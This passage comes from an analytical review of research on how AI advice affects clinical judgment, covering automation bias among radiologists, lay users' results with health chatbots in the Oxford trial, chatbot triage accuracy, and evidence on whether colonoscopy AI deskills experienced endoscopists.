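Radiology is a better test of whether expertise protects people, because experienced radiologists would get many cases right on their own, and wrong advice could make them less accurate. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed came from an AI but which the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

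| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade more than half the time, though they were still right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. When a suggestion was too high, inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely to follow it than either of the other groups.

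When the advice was right, by contrast, the groups were within 3 points of each other. A hospital using an accurate AI might see almost no difference between its junior and senior staff. If the suggestions had been wrong 5% of the time, inexperienced radiologists would have scored about 77% overall and very experienced ones about 80%, based on the figures in the table. The hospital could reasonably conclude that it no longer needs experts for this work, although experts would be much more likely to catch the AI's errors.

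The experiment doesn't show how many right answers the radiologists gave up, because nobody graded the mammograms without advice. The two columns cover different mammograms, and those with wrong suggestions may have been harder to grade. Experienced radiologists may also have done better on those mammograms because they were better at grading, even if they were just as inclined to follow a suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the share of wrong suggestions was far higher than in systems hospitals use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients.

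In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI sometimes marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the vessel wall. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as normal without AI, but only 23% with the false alarms. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers.

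All three groups started at about the same level on these scans, so unaided accuracy can't explain why they responded differently. Inexperienced readers changed their minds about roughly two thirds of the scans they had rated normal, while very experienced readers showed no overall change. This is probably the clearest evidence that expertise helps people reject wrong advice. But each group had only three readers, so one unusually cautious or trusting person could account for much of the difference.

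In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, the least experienced doctors gained most from AI advice. The most experienced doctors also gained, and they were not misled when the advice was wrong.

Experts may have resisted the false aneurysms better than the wrong mammogram grades because a marked blood vessel is easier to check. An experienced reader can look at the spot and recognise a harmless variation. A suggested grade sums up the whole image, so checking it takes nearly as much work as grading the mammogram from scratch. Sánchez offers a similar explanation, as a hypothesis, for why AI seems to help doctors more with detecting abnormalities than with open-ended diagnosis.

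If this is right, experts should be more vulnerable when an AI fails to mark something, because they have no particular spot to check. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten professional readers from Britain's national breast-screening programme. On cancers that the AI had missed, the typical reader found 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors. In the 2013 reanalysis of British mammogram readings, the most skilled readers seemed to have the same weakness.

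Noticing an AI's error doesn't always lead to the right decision. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiology residents on breast images with wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases that residents graded correctly, they still changed their recommendation for the patient to match the AI's estimate, which an experiment that recorded only the grades would have missed.

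### Doctors and wrong chatbot advice

Doctors can often check a chatbot's reasoning against their own knowledge, so we might expect them to catch its mistakes if they know that chatbots make them. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians completed a 20-hour course on AI and then worked through six written patient cases, consulting GPT-4o if they wished. For a random half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious mistakes into GPT-4o's suggestions for three of the cases.

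Physicians offered flawed chatbot suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted the chatbot, so the average effect on those who did was probably about 1.4 times the difference between the groups.

The trial shows that trained physicians can still be misled, but it can't show whether the course helped because every participant had taken it. It also doesn't compare physicians with lay people or beginners, and an inexperienced doctor might have been misled much more.

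Sánchez cites another experiment in which researchers attributed the same wrong advice either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Physicians may therefore not be unusually trusting of machines, and part of what researchers call automation bias may be a general tendency to take advice when a case is uncertain.

In other trials, physicians have made too little use of a chatbot. Sánchez also reviews an experiment in which 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases using their usual reference sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians could have scored much higher by accepting more of its reasoning, though the trial didn't measure whether they rejected good answers or asked questions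 that failed to produce them. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the more accurate a chatbot is, the more right answers a sceptical doctor will lose by rejecting its advice.

### Experts who reject right advice

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can develop into cancer. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied how 22 doctors, four of them experts in the condition, judged videos of it with help from an AI that marked suspicious areas. Each doctor judged 48 videos alone and then again with the AI, so the published counts are enough to calculate every quantity in the formula.

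| | 18 non-experts | 4 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone (u) | 68% | 71% |
| Switched to right advice when wrong (r) | 38% (70 of 183) | 28% (16 of 57) |
| Switched to wrong advice when right (w) | 29% (15 of 52) | 28% (5 of 18) |
| Accuracy with AI | 75% | 74% |

The experts were no better than the non-experts at resisting wrong advice, and they rejected right advice more often when they were mistaken. As a result, the non-experts caught up with them. The difference in how the two groups responded to right advice could be chance, especially with only four experts, and the experts' result for wrong advice is based on only 18 decisions.

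Roser and colleagues instead emphasise a weaker result, that experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to change a right answer to a wrong one even though the AI's suggestion was right (p = 0.04). This happened five times among experts and six times among non-experts. It is also an odd measure of distrust, because the doctor's first answer agreed with the AI's. Some doctors may have changed their minds because they watched the video a second time.

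The experts may have rejected good advice because they were poorly calibrated. They were consistently more confident than the non-experts, but only 3 points more accurate. When the researchers asked doctors why they had disregarded the AI, many could give no specific reason beyond a sense that its answer "did not feel right". Here, that intuition led doctors to reject many more right suggestions than wrong ones.

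The AI was right in about 85% of the videos, so every doctor would have done better by always following it. Roser and colleagues suggest that this would have produced correct answers in about 16% more cases. That figure includes the cases where the doctors were wrong and the AI was right, but it doesn't subtract the 5% where the doctors were right and the AI was wrong, so the net gain would have been about 11 points.

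Some evidence suggests the same under-reliance occurs outside medicine. Qian and Wexler (2024), in *Take It, Leave It, or Fix It*, gave 76 software engineers a ten-question exam on their company's rules for writing Java code. They could use ordinary reference material and Bard, an early Google chatbot. Bard alone got about 7.5 questions right and the engineers averaged 4.9, so most of them had a lot to gain from its advice.

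Engineers with more expertise, as measured mainly by company records of their work, rejected Bard's answers more often and were less likely to use it to correct their own mistakes. When engineers had to criticise a piece of code, Bard improved the scores of novices but not of experts, partly because experts had more often answered correctly before consulting it. The experiment used a chatbot that is now badly out of date, so experts might trust a current one more. But it shows that a person can have more expertise than her colleagues and still be less accurate than the AI whose answers she rejects.

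### A fairer test of expertise

In some of these studies, experts seem to reject more advice whether it is right or wrong, while in others they seem to pick out the errors. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving lay people, students, family doctors and specialists the same task. The task should be easy enough that even lay people often answer correctly on their own, so that wrong advice could mislead them. The mole task would work, because lay people were right about 70% of the time without help.

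For each mole, researchers should randomly assign participants to receive right or wrong advice. That would remove the doubt about the mammogram experiment, where the AI's errors may have fallen on harder images. Researchers should also record each person's answer before showing the advice, and include a separate group who see the advice immediately, since people may behave differently when they haven't committed to an answer.

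The experiment would need many more cases in which the person is right and the advice is wrong. Suppose novices give up their right answer in 30% of these cases and experts in 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 290 such cases in each group. The skin study had only about 20 among its doctors, and the Barrett's study had 18 among its experts. If participants are right 70% of the time and each receives four wrong suggestions, each group would need about 100 people, or somewhat more because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

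If experts gave up fewer right answers than novices but accepted as many corrections, we could say that they notice the AI's errors. If they also accepted fewer corrections, they might simply be taking less advice. A second experiment should use scans to compare responses to the AI's false alarms with responses to abnormalities it leaves unmarked, because experts may be good at dismissing false alarms but no better than novices at finding unmarked abnormalities.

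## Whether lay people do better with a chatbot than without one

An AI that classifies moles works from a photograph, so its advice doesn't depend on how well the user describes the mole. A chatbot usually has only what the user types to work from. She has to decide which symptoms to mention and then which of the chatbot's suggestions to act on. If she does either badly, even a model that could have given the right answer may not help her.

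### The Oxford trial

The main evidence comes from a randomised trial led by the University of Oxford, which appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine falling ill at home. In one scenario, they were a 20-year-old student who developed a terrible headache at the cinema.

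Participants chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions, and an answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition on their list.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, most often the National Health Service (NHS) site.

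When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did significantly better than the chatbot users at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times higher, which implies that a little under half of the control group's answers were correct. The two groups were about equally good at choosing what to do.

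On the project's web page, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. The trial supports this for naming conditions, but it found no significant difference in what people would do about their symptoms, which probably matters more for their health. The control group also had the NHS website, which is free and reliable. People without a source like that might do worse without a chatbot. Participants were reading about symptoms rather than feeling them, so their descriptions may have differed from those of real patients.

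### Where the answer got lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of their conversations with users, compared with 95% when they were given the whole scenario. Much of this drop came from information that users left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later.

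Two people given the headache scenario described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a warning sign of bleeding around the brain. A doctor would know to ask about this, but a lay user may not know that it matters.

Even more was lost between the chatbot's suggestions and the user's answer. The chatbot suggested a relevant condition in 69% of cases, but users listed one in under 35%. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions users then listed, 39% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. The weaker business owners in the Kenyan trial may have had similar trouble choosing among an AI's ideas.

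The scoring exaggerates this second loss. Wrong conditions were not penalized, so a user who copied down everything the chatbot suggested would have been scored correct about 69% of the time. Users listed only 1.3 conditions on average, perhaps because they wanted to name the most likely one. But the control group was scored the same way and still did better.

OpenAI says it has phased out the model used in the trial and that its current models are much better at health questions, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). But more medical knowledge alone wouldn't have helped users much with naming conditions. If the same share of correct answers were still lost in conversation, a model that was always right on the full scenario would have raised users' score from about 34.5% to 36%. Newer models would have to reduce that loss by asking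 for missing details or making their advice easier to follow.

Developers can't easily check whether a chatbot helps lay people unless they test it with real people. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients also did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

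Some medical training may be enough for a person to benefit much more from a chatbot. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The students may have been better than lay people at describing a case and judging the reply. But they also had more to gain, because some of the diseases were obscure. In one case, 85% of the students with a model chose the correct diagnosis, and none of those without one did.

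### Chatbots that ask the questions

If lay users don't know what to mention, a chatbot could interview them as a doctor would. In *SymptomAI*, Google researchers Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested this on people with real symptoms. They randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five chatbots built on Gemini. One let the user guide the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

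Some participants later reported what a clinician had diagnosed, and the researchers checked whether that diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five suggestions. All four interviewing chatbots were more accurate than the one that let users lead, by about 28% on average. Accuracy did not differ significantly between chatbots that asked the standard questions doctors learn and those that chose their own.

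The chatbots' lists were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations. The comparison is limited because the clinicians couldn't ask their own questions or examine anyone.

The trial gives good evidence that a chatbot can recover much of what users leave out. It doesn't show whether users were better off, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list and not what users believed or did afterwards. A user given five diagnoses still has to choose among them, which many people in the Oxford trial failed to do correctly. The Breda trial also had no group without a chatbot, and its accuracy figures cover only people who reported a diagnosis.

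In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed their own health questions with both an ordinary Gemini model and a version trained to ask for context. They preferred the version that asked for context, finding it more helpful and better suited to their situation. But users' satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy. In the Oxford trial, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, although they had done no better on either task.

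In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), experts reviewed lay people's health conversations with widely used models and found that problems with structure and sensitivity became more apparent as the conversations went on.

Some questions depend on things that the chatbot can't see and the user can't judge. Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*, studied 73 skin-cancer patients who practised dressing a wound and could ask questions of a voice assistant that a researcher secretly operated. Of the 160 questions that needed an answer, 42% depended on the patient's own situation, such as whether the object in her hand was the tape or whether the dressing was the right size.

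The researchers then put the same questions to seven language models. Giving the models the full procedure and a medical handout reduced their average error rate from 68% to 55%, though the best model still got 39% of questions wrong. But when given the procedure, six of the seven models more often moved on to a later step before the patient had confirmed finishing the current one. Better medical knowledge would not help with the tape, though a camera might.

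The same problem could easily arise outside medicine. A tenant who asks a chatbot about an eviction notice may not know that the date she received it matters, and someone asking about a pension may not mention a debt. But these trials are all medical, so they can't show how much information people leave out when they ask about law or money.

### How urgently to seek care

A lay user who knows how soon to see a doctor may not need to know what disease she has. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. A month later, researchers in New York published an evaluation of its safety, the first independent one according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

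Researchers gave a chatbot 60 written cases, each in 16 versions, and compared its advice with that of three doctors. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that the chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies and too urgent in 65% of cases that could wait. The chatbot did recognise classic emergencies such as strokes.

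The 52% figure is weakly supported. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that it comes from only four of the 60 cases, two of asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes. In the basic versions of those four, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency once. The test also made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters and didn't let it ask questions. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI made a similar objection, that it designed the product for people to ask follow-up questions and add context.

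Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same four cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original format, the models underestimated the urgency 17% of the time. This rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases as ordinary messages and let the models answer freely.

All of those free answers recommended seeing a doctor the same day, which was scored as less urgent than going to an emergency department. Sixty percent also told the patient to seek more urgent care if she had some further symptom. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that a chatbot would behave this way in a normal conversation, where the patient could reply.

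This defence of the models is reasonable, but it leaves part of the decision to the patient. Advice to go to hospital "if your breathing gets worse" helps only someone who can tell when that has happened. In an example from *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice to patients, ChatGPT-5.5 answered a person who felt dizzy. It should have asked one specific question first, but it asked it at the very end, where a dizzy person could easily miss it. *CARE-Bench* also reports that 36% of adults have basic or lower health literacy.

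A chatbot can also avoid missing emergencies by overstating the urgency of milder cases. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested advice on mental-health problems of differing urgency. One model, Mistral Large, recognised all 28 emergencies but judged the urgency correctly in only 44% of cases overall. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how dangerous a missed emergency is and how many people would go to emergency rooms unnecessarily.

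### What people would do otherwise

Supporters of health chatbots argue that comparing chatbots with doctors is unfair, because many users would not have seen a doctor. Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room* points out that people want answers between appointments, and that a search engine often gives them conflicting explanations and no clear next step. A chatbot can answer at any hour and explain the answer again in simpler words. Someone who has no doctor nearby, or can't afford one, could benefit from advice that a doctor would consider mediocre.

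*Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises research in which an AI symptom checker made real patients less uncertain and led them to use health services more appropriately. That research tracked how patients' intentions changed after they used the tool, so it doesn't show that the tool was better than a web search.

Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the supervising physicians never needed to stop a conversation under the safety rules they had agreed in advance, but they stepped in to correct or supplement up to six conversations. The researchers didn't compare these patients with others who had no chatbot, and patients at home would have no physician watching.

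But some chatbot users do have a doctor they could see. *CARE-Bench* cites a survey by KFF, a health research organisation, in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. A wrong answer could lead these people to skip a visit that would have caught the problem.

The formula for tasks with two possible answers shows how much the alternative matters. Suppose 100 people have an emergency and each asks a chatbot whether to seek emergency care. Suppose they switch to right advice 44% of the time and to wrong advice 30%, as lay people did when they judged moles with written explanations. The table shows how many more of them would seek emergency care.

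| Would have gone without the chatbot | Chatbot misses 17% of emergencies | Chatbot misses 52% of emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | +7.5 | −4.4 |
| 40 of 100 | +20.0 | +6.6 |

A chatbot that misses half of all emergencies would harm people who usually make the right decision without it, but it would help people who mostly stay at home in an emergency. A country with few doctors and poor health information might therefore benefit from a chatbot that would do harm elsewhere. The table leaves out unnecessary visits, which would count against the chatbot in both groups.

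It also assumes that the chatbot's mistakes are unrelated to the user's, which is probably too optimistic. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health was much more likely to recommend less urgent care when the case description played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7). A person who thinks her chest pain is nothing will tend to describe it that way. The chatbot would then be most likely to miss emergencies in the people who most need it to correct them.

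Chatbots can also accept a user's false beliefs. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study* describes a test in which even the most reliable chatbot treated more than 10% of fabricated claims as true, and the worst accepted more than half. The mole experiment suggested that lay people would struggle to notice such errors.

The Oxford trial only weakly supports another worry among critics, that a chatbot's confident wording makes people more certain of wrong answers. When Bean and colleagues asked people to justify their decisions, one said the AI "seemed pretty confident". But chatbot users were on average no more confident in their judgments of urgency than the control group, and those with Command R+ were less confident. These averages could still hide greater confidence in wrong answers.

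Many reports on chatbot safety only rate the answers. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reports that a fifth of the answers from five popular chatbots in one test were "highly problematic". This is a good reason to improve chatbots, but it doesn't show whether people would have found better information elsewhere, or whether they would have acted on the bad answers.

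### A trial that would settle it

Trials now under way should answer parts of the question. Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* describes a Chinese trial that will compare DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, with a search engine. Participants will first guess without help, so the researchers can count how often each source corrects a wrong answer and how often it changes a right one to a wrong one.

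A trial in Lahore, due to finish in July 2027, targets both losses that the Oxford team found. According to Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, it will give 220 people either an ordinary version of GPT-4o or one that asks questions before answering and then sets out the possible conditions, how likely each is and what to do. Both groups will have a chatbot, so the trial can show whether the new design is better than the ordinary one but not whether either is better than having no chatbot. Its results will also come from GPT-4o, which is already an old model.

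A decisive trial would recruit people while they have a real health worry and record what they intend to do. It would then randomly assign them to their usual sources without a chatbot, a current general-purpose assistant, or an assistant that interviews them and recommends one clear action. Doctors who don't know which group each person was in would later judge whether that person sought the right care in time, using medical records and, for those who stayed at home, a follow-up call. The researchers should report missed emergencies and unnecessary visits separately, because an average could hide a dangerous increase in missed emergencies.

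Such a trial would have to be large. Each group would need about 540 people with an emergency to give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 77.5%, as in the table, in the share who seek emergency care. If 5% of participants had an emergency, each group would need nearly 11,000 people. The Fitbit study recruited 13,917 people in less than a year, so a large company or health service could feasibly run a trial of this size.

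Comparing a chatbot with a web search is also becoming harder because search engines now show AI summaries. These were uncommon during the Oxford trial, and the Lahore researchers plan to switch them off with a browser extension. That gives a cleaner test of the chatbot, but a trial meant to guide policy should leave the summaries on, since people searching at home will usually see them.

The researchers should also measure participants' health literacy before the trial starts. An assistant could improve the average result by helping educated users a lot while leaving those who struggle to describe their symptoms no better off, or worse off.

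## Whether experienced practitioners lose skill

The best-known evidence that experienced doctors lose skill after relying on AI comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera through the large bowel to find and remove growths before they become cancer.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software, which marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination, came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those on AI-off days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre, while doctors got used to the tool.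 The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the rate doesn't show how many adenomas a doctor missed, and it depends partly on how many adenomas the patients had.

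| Colonoscopies | Number | At least one adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms and for differences between doctors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89). This is probably the study behind the 6% fall that Bengio and colleagues cite in the *International AI Safety Report*.

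The rate fell at all four centres, from 39.7% to about 28% at the centre that started highest but only slightly at the one that started lowest. It fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's fall could be chance. The five women therefore account for about two thirds of the overall fall. The confidence interval was calculated as if every colonoscopy were independent, so it is probably too narrow.

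Budzyń and colleagues point out that results may have fallen furthest at the best centres because those centres had been lucky beforehand. Luck could explain why results fell more at some centres than at others, but it wouldn't explain a fall in the average unless someone had chosen these centres for their good results.

### Other explanations for the fall

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes over the same period. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain that the extra work could have lowered detection.

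The doctors may not have been busier overall, because the suspension freed time they had spent on screening. But the centres used that time to see more patients from their waiting lists, and those patients may have had fewer adenomas.

The later patients were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for measured differences hardly changed the odds ratio, which went from 0.70 to 0.69. But the adjustment was crude, because it split patients only into those under 60 and those 60 or over, and the researchers didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

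Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remain. She notes that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. She also finds it unclear whether the study's random assignment by date covered all the later patients examined without AI. Even if it did, it would make the later patients examined with and without AI comparable with each other, but not with the earlier patients.

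Detection on AI-on days was also lower than expected. Across 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. If the Polish patients had been similar throughout and AI had helped as much as in those trials, detection with AI should have risen above 28.4%, but it was 25.3%. The doctors may have searched so much less carefully that the AI couldn't make up for it. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rate on days with and without AI. Both explanations fit the study's data, and the shortfall on AI-on days could also be chance.

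Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. They argue that if the doctors had lost skill, the number of adenomas per patient and the number of advanced adenomas should also have fallen, and neither fell significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds. Adenomas per colonoscopy also fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, but this measure is noisier. Advanced adenomas held steady at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but the margin of error is about 0.03. They are also usually larger, so a less attentive doctor would probably miss them last.

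Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to test whether the effect is real. They say this in their reply to *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025) and other correspondence.

### Follow-up studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The six experienced endoscopists found one in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced ones improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then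 fell to 36.3% without it. After allowing for differences between the doctors, the researchers found that the less experienced group was about as good after AI was removed as before it was introduced. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

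The Norwegian result has other possible explanations. AI made no measurable difference to the experienced doctors while they had it, so they may never have relied on it. The group was too small to rule out a loss, since the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, which a less careful doctor might be most likely to miss.

A Japanese study is a closer comparison with Poland because its doctors kept switching between rooms with and without AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at one centre over three years. On colonoscopies without AI, doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. This suggests that the fall in detection seen in Poland does not always follow when doctors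 use AI on some days and not others.

But three years of practice could hide a loss of skill, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the results reassuring but notes that some of the researchers developed the AI.

Henry and East (2026) read the Japanese data less favourably in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. They note that doctors found more dangerous growths without AI, and suggest that AI distracts doctors with trivial ones. *Reply to Henry and East* puts the proportion of high-grade adenomas at 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it, and the proportion of cancers at 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it.

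These percentages appear to be shares of all the growths found, and doctors found many more small growths with AI. The two groups had the same number of patients, so the raw counts are easier to compare. Doctors found similar numbers of high-grade adenomas, 79 without AI and 72 with it, but they found 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. Chance would produce a gap as large as the one in cancers about 4% of the time. According to the reply, the patients in the two groups probably differed, because the cancers averaged 2 cm across and a doctor would hardly need AI to see them.

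In October 2026, Sánchez classed deskilling as an early signal because his review found direct evidence of it only in the Polish study. His search missed the Norwegian and Japanese studies, which weaken the case for deskilling. None of the three studies randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI.

### Whether the tools help in the first place

Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that deskilling may have inflated AI's apparent benefit in earlier trials. If using AI makes doctors worse at colonoscopies without it, a trial that compares the two will exaggerate the benefit. In Poland, the detection rate was 3 percentage points higher with AI than without it, but still 3 points lower than before doctors started using AI.

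A trial at Stanford avoided this problem by using earlier colonoscopies for comparison. For *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance* (2023), Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues gave 24 endoscopists an AI tool for three months. The endoscopists found adenomas in 40.1% of 619 colonoscopies with the tool, compared with 41.8% of 619 before it. Ladabaum and colleagues also allowed for changes at five sites without AI, and still found no significant effect. The margin of error is wide enough to include a moderate benefit or a small harm. The trial wasn't randomised, although Margondai and colleagues say it was. According to Zhou, who works at Stanford, the unit didn't keep the tool.

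Other evidence fits the deskilling explanation poorly. Maas, Rath and colleagues (2024), in *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, randomly assigned patients of experienced endoscopists to colonoscopy with or without AI. Deskilling should exaggerate the benefit of AI in this kind of trial by lowering detection without it, but detection was 38.4% with AI and 37.7% without.

*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system. The study compared 42 facilities that had AI with 97 control facilities and found that AI raised detection among doctors of all skill levels. Doctors at the control facilities presumably worked without AI, so it can't have weakened their skills. AI therefore probably helps in some settings, and deskilling is unlikely to explain all of the benefit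 seen in trials.

### How AI could weaken a skill

Doctors may search less when they expect the AI to find things. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI, and a mammography study in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. In a letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov argue that endoscopists start looking for the AI's marks instead of polyps. Ladabaum and colleagues worry that doctors also examine less of the bowel wall with the camera, because the AI makes them feel that the examination is thorough. The software can't correct for this because it can only mark what appears on camera.

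Lack of practice is another possible cause. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a *Nature* news feature, describes accountants who had used automated software (not AI) for more than ten years. When their firm took the software away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

This explanation doesn't fit the Polish study well. Those doctors had used AI for only about three months, and they still did nearly half their colonoscopies without it. If AI caused the fall, it more likely changed how carefully they looked than what they could see. They might then recover quickly once they stopped using it, while the accountants would have had to relearn their work.

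AI may also reduce the feedback doctors get on their own skill, though none of these studies tested this. A doctor who finds a polyp alone learns that her way of searching works, but if the software marks it first, she doesn't learn whether she would have noticed it. Levartovsky and Kopylov add that current tools don't warn doctors when they have left part of the bowel unseen or finished too fast.

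Lenharo writes that deskilling is starting to happen in medicine and other fields, and cites a survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses worried about it. The survey doesn't show that deskilling itself is common. The article appeared two weeks after the Norwegian study but doesn't mention it.

### Which skills pilots lose

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience.

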